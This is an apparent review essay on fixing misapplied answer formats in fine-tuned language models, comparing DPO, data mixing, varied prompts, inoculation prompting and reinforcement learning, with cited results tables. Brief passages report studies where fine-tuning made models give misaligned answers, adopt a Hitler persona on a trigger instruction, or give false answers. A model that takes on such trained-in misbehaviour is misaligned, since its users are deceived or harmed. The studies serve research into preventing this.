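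The special pairs were meant to solve a problem with long answers. Suppose an answer contains 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and training makes each of them 0.1 per cent more likely. Together they add about 2.0 to the answer's log probability, while a closing tag whose probability rises from 50 to 90 per cent adds only 0.59. When both answers in a pair contain the same reasoning, its contribution cancels and the loss depends on the tag.

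However, the 3,000 pairs may not have caused the improvement. The other 20,000 favoured answers with less repetition, and their rejected answers tended to be long. A model that keeps writing until it runs out of space never reaches its closing tag, so training it to be brief could also have reduced the missing tags. Training one copy on the 20,000 pairs alone would have shown whether it did.

### Endless repetition

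Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used DPO to reduce repetition in two models, with 7 and 29 billion parameters. They counted an answer as repetitive if a passage of more than 20 characters appeared at least seven times, or one of more than 100 characters appeared at least twice in a row. They called it a cycle if the model repeated itself until it ran out of space.

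They collected requests that had led to repetition from an archive of their models' answers, and generated answers without repetition to the same requests. This gave about 40,000 pairs, and a script could identify which answer to reject. They kept only pairs in which both answers were reasonably predictable under the model to be trained, as measured by perplexity. An answer's perplexity is *e* raised to its average negative log probability per token. They set the limit so that 95 per cent of the model's own answers would pass. About 7,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger.

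| Model | Cycles before | Cycles after | Repetitions before | Repetitions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.19% | 0.42% | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29 billion parameters | 9.41% | 2.42% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

These rates come from requests that tend to provoke the fault, so ordinary users would have seen it less often. Of all the developers' reports, this one is closest to the test for misapplied formats, because it defines the fault in advance and counts it before and after training. Training greatly reduced the fault, but the bigger model still repeated itself in more than 8 per cent of answers.

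Kutalev and Markoff also provide some evidence for using the model's own answers in the pairs. They trained the 7B model on each of three general preference datasets and compared its answers with those of the SFT model. About 200,000 pairs that didn't match the model's own way of writing gave it 57 per cent of the wins, but it became worse at some kinds of task. The 380,000 pairs left after perplexity filtering of a larger collection gave it 64 per cent, with slight losses on two of the ten kinds of task. Just 11,000 pairs of the model's own answers, on which three human judges had agreed, also gave it 64 per cent, without such losses. The number of passes and the learning rate varied between runs, and the small dataset had more careful labels, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason for its success.

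### How CantoneseLLM v2 repaired one format and damaged another

*CantoneseLLM v2* used DPO to restore a missing format, which made the model much worse at giving a bare letter on request. To build models that reason in Cantonese, the developers started from two Qwen3 base models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. After further pretraining on text related to Hong Kong, they turned these into chat models without any training, by adding the difference between the weights of Qwen's official chat and base models. They then applied SFT on about 75,000 examples, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.

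SFT harmed both models, but in different ways. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without reasoning, and to preserve this choice the developers removed the reasoning from a quarter of its training examples, leaving an empty pair of tags. When they later sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts from the SFT data, 64.5 per cent had empty tags, far more than in the training data. The developers suggest that the model overused the empty tags because they were so easy to predict. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a copy without such examples. The model sometimes closed an empty block and then worked through the problem in its answer instead.

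The larger model still produced reasoning but often failed to end it. On the developers' multiple-choice benchmark, 24.9 per cent of its responses reached the 16,384-token limit. On one algebra question, it found the right answer within 7,000 tokens, then kept generating doubts about it until it had used nearly 16,000.

For DPO, the developers had each SFT model write four candidate answers to each prompt. They scored the candidates by combining Gemini 3.5 Flash's judgement with measures of the reasoning's language and length and the answer's length. The best eligible candidate became the chosen answer, provided its final answer was longer than the rejected one. This produced 12,204 pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the 30B model.

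The table gives the average benchmark score after each stage.

| Stage | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.80 | 73.16 |

DPO restored 10.19 of the 20.52 points that the 8B model had lost through SFT. The model left its reasoning empty on six of eight sample tasks before DPO and on none afterwards. Its scores rose in every category, which is consistent with the developers' view that SFT had disrupted its reasoning rather than erased its knowledge. In the 30B model, DPO halved the share of responses that hit the token limit, to 12.5 per cent. That model's MMLU score rose by 15.93 points, but its scores in the other four categories barely improved or fell.

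Bare-letter answers also fell to 10 per cent at this stage, after SFT had already reduced them from 99 to 70 per cent. This rate counts benchmark answers that consist only of an option letter. It does not measure accuracy or the share of answers that the scoring software can read. For example, "B, because the lease had expired" is not counted, although it begins with a letter that the software can use. The developers give these figures while discussing the 30B model but do not explicitly say which model they come from.

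On the Hong Kong law questions, the software marked 75 responses correct before DPO and 65 after. Only 55 of the 84 responses after DPO began with an option letter, so the software must have accepted at least ten that didn't. Formatting may explain the whole drop, as the developers suggest, but these figures can't rule out that some of it came from wrong answers.

The second fall happened because the pairs rewarded length and never rewarded following a format instruction, but SFT had already made the model less likely to give a bare letter. On the log-odds scale of the two-parameter model, the odds of writing more than a letter rose from −4.60 to −0.85 during SFT, a shift of 3.75, and then to 2.20 during DPO, a shift of 3.04. If DPO had caused the same shift in a model that still gave bare letters 99 per cent of the time, about 83 per cent of its answers would still have been bare letters.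 The fall during DPO was so large partly because SFT had brought the model close to even odds between the two kinds of answer.

### What reinforcement learning added

The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. The reward for an answer was

$$R=m_{\text{lang}}\;g_{\text{fmt}}\left(0.5\,r_{\text{task}}+0.5\,\bar r_{\text{aux}}\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>task</sub> measures success at the task, and the auxiliary term averages three scores, one each for the reasoning steps, the length of the reasoning and the length of the answer. The format gate *g*<sub>fmt</sub> is 1 if the output starts with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning and 0 otherwise. The factor *m*<sub>lang</sub> runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model writes in the right language and script. Both factors multiply the rest of the reward, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets no reward.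 If the developers had added the language score to the auxiliary terms instead, it would have made up only an eighth of the reward, and the model could have stopped writing in Cantonese to get more answers right.

Training began with 7,473 arithmetic problems and then moved on to six kinds of task. One tested whether the model followed explicit instructions, such as writing a given number of paragraphs, and another required output in a specified data format. The preference pairs had covered neither skill. In the 30B model, validation reward rose by 0.153 for instruction following and by 0.082 for structured output.

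The 30B model's benchmark average rose by 8.99 points, to within 1.20 points of its level before SFT. The 8B model's average rose by 3.62 points but remained 6.71 points below its earlier level. Some of this recovery could come from answers that the scoring software could read again, but it is unclear how much, because the main text does not report a bare-letter rate for this stage. The stage took 441 GPU-hours for the 8B model, compared with 14 for DPO.

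### Preference data can be narrow too

The preference pairs for *CantoneseLLM v2* covered more than 12,000 prompts for each model, but in every pair the chosen final answer was the longer one. The models went on to give longer answers even when a prompt asked for a single letter, much as a model trained only on exam questions with letter answers can give letters in reply to other prompts. Exam pairs with the bare letter as the chosen answer could have helped to prevent this.

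They also found that longer answers weren't necessarily better. They had told the model to be extremely detailed for half of the candidate answers, expecting this to improve them, but the judge preferred the plain ones. On the 8B model's answers, the plain version won for 54.2 per cent of prompts and the detailed version for 19.9 per cent.

Preference data can favour longer answers even if no one asks for them. In the general dataset that Kutalev and Markoff collected, the better answer was the longer one in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the kind of task. A model they trained to predict human choices exaggerated this pattern. When it judged summaries written by their own SFT model, it agreed with people 72 per cent of the time if the better summary was longer, but only 34 per cent if it was shorter. Pairs labelled by such a model would favour length more strongly than pairs labelled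 by people.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, encountered a related problem while teaching a model new facts. They used reference answers as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference answers only in features such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO made these correct answers less likely and didn't improve the model's accuracy.

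Their solution is to reverse the pairs that differ only in style. Suppose a share *p* of the pairs has a real factual difference, and every pair pushes the model towards the style of the reference answers with the same strength. If the reversed pairs have weight *w*, the total push towards that style is proportional to

$$p-w(1-p)$$

which is zero when *w* = *p*/(1 − *p*). With two factual pairs and three that differ only in style, *w* is 2/3, and the pushes of 2 and −3 × 2/3 cancel. What remains at the start of training is the difference in facts. With this change, the same reference answers did improve accuracy. The cancellation is exact only before the model has moved, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

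Training on the reversed pairs caused a new format problem. It lowered the probability of the reference answers, including the token that ends them, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to leave that token out of the loss.

Developers who want to remove option lists can't reverse whole pairs, since this would teach the model to write lists again. But they could use the same arithmetic to balance length. If the chosen answer is longer in 78 per cent of the pairs, giving the other 22 per cent a weight of about 3.5 would make the length differences roughly cancel, provided they are similar in size in both groups. The model could then learn to avoid lists with less training pressure to become verbose.

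Penalising length directly is riskier. When the Ling Team added a length penalty to DPO, the answers became shorter, but the models did worse than with ordinary DPO, particularly at mathematics and code. The team suspects that the penalty discouraged the long solutions that hard problems need. It also found that adding more answers to the same prompts slightly lowered performance, which suggests that developers should focus on finding different prompts.

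### Whether SFT would have done as well

Most of these reports compare a model only with an earlier version of itself. If the fault becomes rarer after DPO, the cause could be the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, or simply the presence of good answers in the training data. Training a second copy by SFT on the same prompts and chosen answers would help separate these causes. Neither the Ling Team nor Kutalev and Markoff report doing so for their format repairs. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports only one run of each stage for each model, because of limited computing power.

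Only Li and colleagues included something like this control. They used rejection sampling, with the model's best answers to the same prompts. DPO scored half a point higher than rejection sampling on MT-Bench, but the settings favoured DPO.

Other evidence suggests that SFT can repair a good deal when it has suitable data. After the Ling Team trained Ring-Lite-Distill on 2.59 million reasoning examples, its IFEval score fell from 79.4 to 34.9. A second round of SFT, on 340,000 general examples mixed with 550,000 reasoning examples, raised the score to 75.4, recovering about 91 per cent of the loss, and left the reasoning scores unchanged on average. The team then used DPO to deal with the tags that were still missing. The SFT data had nearly 40 times as many examples as the DPO data had pairs, so SFT may have been more expensive.

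*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a LessWrong post, describes Qwen models that stopped using their usual LaTeX and markdown formatting after SFT on answers from a Llama model. SFT on the original model's own answers then restored abilities the models had lost. In the LLaVA trial, too, SFT on LLaVA's own best answers helped, while SFT on Gemini's answers did harm. A fair test of DPO against SFT should therefore use chosen answers from the model being repaired, because other answers would put SFT at a disadvantage.

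Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, question whether the preference loss is necessary. They point out that, without the reference model, the quantity inside the DPO loss is the SFT loss on the rejected answer minus the SFT loss on the chosen one. DPO mainly adds information about what to avoid, and they claim that continued SFT can match preference-based training if it gets this information another way. If this also holds for format, the rejected answers could matter more than the choice of DPO.

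One could test this on a model that overuses option lists by training three copies on the same everyday prompts. The first would get SFT on the chosen answers, the second DPO on the pairs, and the third DPO on pairs with half of the labels reversed at random, to show how much DPO changes the model when the labels carry no real preference. Each method's settings would need to be tuned separately. If SFT left lists in 5 per cent of answers and DPO in 2 per cent, about 600 test prompts per copy would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

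## Other remedies and how they compare

Developers who control the SFT data may be able to prevent a format from spreading, which would leave less for DPO to repair. They can vary the training prompts, add ordinary conversation, or request the format in the prompt of every example that uses it. They can also replace some of the SFT with reinforcement learning, which may change the model less.

### Varying the training prompts

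A model can learn to ignore an instruction that never changes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, showed this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on 3,981 moves, always with a prompt that named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Then they renamed the moves in the prompt, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen solved 98 per cent of the puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones.

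When the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring software accepted only the words Qwen had learned in training, its success rate was 93 per cent. The model was still choosing good moves, but it was writing them in the format from its training despite the instruction to use numbers.

To prevent this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four names in each training example with random words and explained those words in the prompt. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen solved. In the last column, the prompt specifies numbers but only answers in the old words count as correct, so a high figure means the model is not following the prompt.

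| Training | Old names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Old words despite the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, move only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Varied names, move only | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Fixed names, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| Varied names, with reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 |

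Varying the names alone almost solved the format problem, but success on the hardest puzzles fell from 19 to 9 per cent. Adding reasoning as well raised it to 40 per cent. That reasoning came from another model that had already had reinforcement learning on the same task, so the recipe takes more training than it appears to. Lin and colleagues also chose their checkpoints using the same scores they report, which inflates all the figures but can't explain a rise from 0 to more than 80 per cent.

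Every prompt in these tests specifies an answer format. Everyday prompts don't, but the two-parameter model suggests that the benefit could extend to them. Suppose half the exam questions ask for a letter and get one, the other half ask for a sentence and get one, and a third parameter responds to the request for a letter. The chance of a letter on an everyday prompt then peaks at about 8 per cent and falls back to about 2 per cent by the time the model gives a letter on request 98.2 per cent of the time. That chance was 50 per cent when every exam answer was a letter, and 12 per cent when the answer format varied but the prompts didn't specify it.

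Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, varied real exam data while building Korean reasoning models. Most of their exam questions had four options. In one version of the data, they added short style directives, such as putting the final answer in a box. In the other, they found similar questions and added the wrong options from those to the original, for up to ten options in total. They dropped questions containing negations, since a borrowed "wrong" option might then be right.

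Models trained with style directives scored about the same as models trained with extra options. Their respective averages on three benchmarks were 49.5 and 49.3 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 56.6 and 58.8 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Son and colleagues used both versions in their final data. Bunn and colleagues found that a model trained on four options did little better than chance with ten, and the extra options address that weakness. But they still teach the model to pick from a list, so they probably wouldn't help with the dinner question. The style directives are closer to what worked in Sokoban, though here they mostly change how the model presents its final answer. The scores are for benchmark questions, so there is no evidence of how either version affects answers to everyday prompts.

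### Mixing in general data

Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, measured how much other data a narrow dataset needs. Reynolds fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model, on simple equations with numerical answers, mixing in different shares of a three-label entailment task that the model could already do.

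| Share of entailment examples | Mathematics accuracy | Entailment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |

Random guessing among three labels would get about a third right, so a score of 16.5 per cent suggests that many answers weren't labels. They were perhaps numbers, though Reynolds didn't count them. Most of the damage occurred in the first 1,000 steps.

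A share of 6.2 per cent of the training data prevented the collapse with almost no loss of performance in mathematics. That share was still about 26,000 examples in each pass through the data, and they came from the same task that the test measured. Everyday prompts are too varied for a developer to cover this way. Each figure also comes from a single run of a small model.

Dubiński and colleagues give a figure for how much general chat data to mix in, although they measured harmful behaviour and not format. When chat made up 10 per cent of a mixture with insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it still gave them when asked for a Python string. They also tried training on the insecure code first and on 10,000 chat examples afterwards. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 0.41 per cent when asked for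 a Python string, compared with 22.3 per cent for a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code. Chat data may therefore help more after the narrow data than alongside it. With exam data, this order could also make the model forget how to answer with a letter when someone wants one.

Developers have not agreed on how much general data to mix into fine-tuning. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses 83 per cent general data and 17 per cent medical data, and reconstructs the general data to stand in for the model's original SFT data. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting, adds about 30,000 general examples to SFT on a specialist subject and about 75,000 general pairs to DPO. According to *Finetune Once* (2025), the best ratio depends on the subject, so developers have to search for it each time. Trying every ratio of specialist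 to general data from 1:1 to 1:10 means processing 65 times as much data as the specialist set contains.

A broad mixture can still teach a model to misapply formats, because it consists of separate datasets, each with its own patterns. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.1. A user wrote a list of plans, such as going for a walk if it's sunny and reading a book if it's raining, and the model replied with a Python program.

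Murray and colleagues built a search tool that looks for prompts on which a model behaves in a given unwanted way. Of the 75 prompts it selected for each model, 32 per cent made Claude Opus 4.5 write unnecessary code and 47 per cent made Tülu 3 do so. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, since the tool is designed to find failures. Tülu 3's training data is public, so the researchers could trace several of its habits to patterns in the SFT data. Removing the skewed examples or adding balancing ones weakened the habits. The habits had survived Tülu 3's later training, which included DPO, so general preference data doesn't necessarily correct a misused format that it doesn't target.

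### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the trait they don't want the model to adopt. They leave the answers unchanged and omit the instruction when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this on two surface traits. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 of them. One copy was trained with a system prompt asking for Spanish, another with one asking for capitals, and a third with only "You are a helpful assistant." The table shows how often each copy used one trait without the other under two new system prompts.

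| System prompt in training | English capitals, "helpful assistant" | Ordinary Spanish, "helpful assistant" | English capitals, "Be concise" added | Ordinary Spanish, "Be concise" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The neutral copy scored near zero throughout because it had learned both traits. Asking for capitals removed them almost completely and left the Spanish. Asking for Spanish was less reliable, because adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled the share of answers in English capitals.

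Tan and colleagues ran an experiment that looks more like a real training mixture. They trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When they added a request for Spanish to the Spanish half only, the trained model always used French. A developer could similarly add "Answer with a single letter" to the exam questions and leave the conversations unchanged. The developers of LLaVA-1.5 did much the same with short answers in 2023.

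Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose the instruction in the toy model already gives a 95 per cent chance of a letter, or log-odds of about +3. Training then has to add only 1 to reach +4, and it splits that increase equally between *b*, *w* and a parameter for the instruction. This raises the chance of a letter on an everyday prompt from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent. A meaningless string in place of the instruction would also get its own parameter, but training would have to raise the log-odds by 8, which would bring the everyday chance to 21 per cent.

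Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. In four of its five tests, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Choosing instructions this way failed in the fifth test, where the base model didn't follow any of them. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write C#, did much worse.

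The link between instruction and trait can even be artificial. After Tan and colleagues taught Qwen that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish. A similar link between "Alice" and capitals had a weaker effect. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a new token with no link to German or capitals didn't confine either trait.

Inoculation needs no new answers, but developers have to know the unwanted trait in advance, and small changes of wording can matter. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection. Inoculation also made one model worse at following instructions when the data didn't contain the unwanted behaviour. In Tan's main experiment, GPT-4.1 was worse at learning to write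 in capitals when the prompt asked for Spanish.

The trait can also return unexpectedly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without the instruction. When the prompt included the instruction, the rate was nearly 100 per cent, and it was substantial in some models even when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. An exam format inoculated against in this way might likewise reappear when a user writes "Don't just give me a letter", so a test should include such requests.

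In a different experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 itself had written the false answers used in training, an instruction with the opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers to other questions. The original instruction still triggered them 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when Qwen had written the training answers.

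### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this disturbs other abilities less than SFT does. Most tasks have many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends towards one close to what the model already does.

Suppose a model answers an exam question correctly in prose 40 per cent of the time, correctly with a bare letter 10 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives 80 per cent prose and 20 per cent letters, the same 4:1 ratio as before. SFT on letters would push the share of letters towards 100 per cent. The KL divergence from the original model is ln 2, or 0.69, if only the correct answers are kept, and ln 10, or 2.30, if every answer is a correct letter. Shenfeld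 and colleagues prove that keeping the correct answers gives the smallest divergence of any distribution that is always correct. They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct model.

They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with different settings. Among copies equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on six older benchmarks, including IFEval, while those trained by SFT lost much more. The loss rose with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting (*R*² = 0.71).

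In a small image-recognition network, the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels would keep the divergence smallest in this network, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The answers in the training data therefore matter more than the choice of method. For the problem of misapplied formats, this suggests collecting the model's own correct answers to exam questions and using SFT on those, in whatever format the model wrote them.

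Sokoban experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that staying close to the starting model may not be enough. With an explicit penalty on KL divergence, Qwen still solved at most 1 per cent of the puzzles with renamed moves, even at the highest strength. With the strongest penalty on parameter movement, it solved 23 to 48 per cent, although parameter movement had been the poorer predictor of forgetting. Both penalties helped Llama with the renamed moves, but its success with the old names fell from 92 per cent to below 80. Two of the weaker KL settings have identical results for both models, which looks like a copying error, so only the larger differences deserve much trust.

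Reinforcement learning also did worse in Sokoban than SFT with varied names and reasoning. That comparison measures how well a skill transfers, not what the model forgets. The Llama run also solved only 43 per cent of puzzles even with the old names, so it may not represent reinforcement learning well. Training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee that it keeps its formats either, since the preference pairs that made bare-letter answers rare in *CantoneseLLM v2* came from the models themselves. If the reward requires a letter, as it did for one model in *Omni-Thinker*, reinforcement learning will favour letters too.

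### Comparing the remedies

The table includes ProMoT, the method of Wang and colleagues that puts the format in a removable prompt, and DPO for comparison.

| Remedy | When developers apply it | Data it needs | Must they know the format in advance? | Evidence on misapplied formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts and answers | During SFT | New versions of the same examples | Partly, to decide what to vary | Strong in two puzzle tasks, untested on everyday prompts |
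| General data | During or after SFT | Varied requests with good answers | No | Indirect, from accuracy and harmful behaviour |
| Inoculation prompting | During SFT | One added instruction | Yes | Direct for language and capitals, untested for option letters |
| ProMoT | Before and during SFT | No extra data, but a way to route requests | No | Direct, but only in models from 2022 or earlier |
| Reinforcement learning | Instead of SFT or after it | Prompts and a way to check answers | No | Indirect, from benchmark scores |
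| DPO | After SFT | Pairs of good and bad answers | Yes, for pairs aimed at a format | Direct for repetition and missing tags, usually without a control |

No published experiment appears to compare DPO with any of the other remedies on a misapplied format. The LLaVA trial by Li and colleagues compared DPO with SFT, but on answer quality. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a related method, SimPO, which learns from preferences without a reference model. On the science questions, it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning caused less, even in a version that learned only from correct answers. But SimPO's rejected answers came from an outside model and its chosen ones from the SFT data, so the result is weak evidence about DPO on a model's own answers.

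Developers can also combine the remedies, but if another remedy works first, rejected answers for DPO become harder to collect. Suppose a change to the SFT data cuts option lists to 2.5 per cent of everyday answers. If developers then sample eight answers per prompt, only about 18 per cent of prompts will produce at least one list, so they would need more than five times as many prompts to collect the same number of rejected answers.
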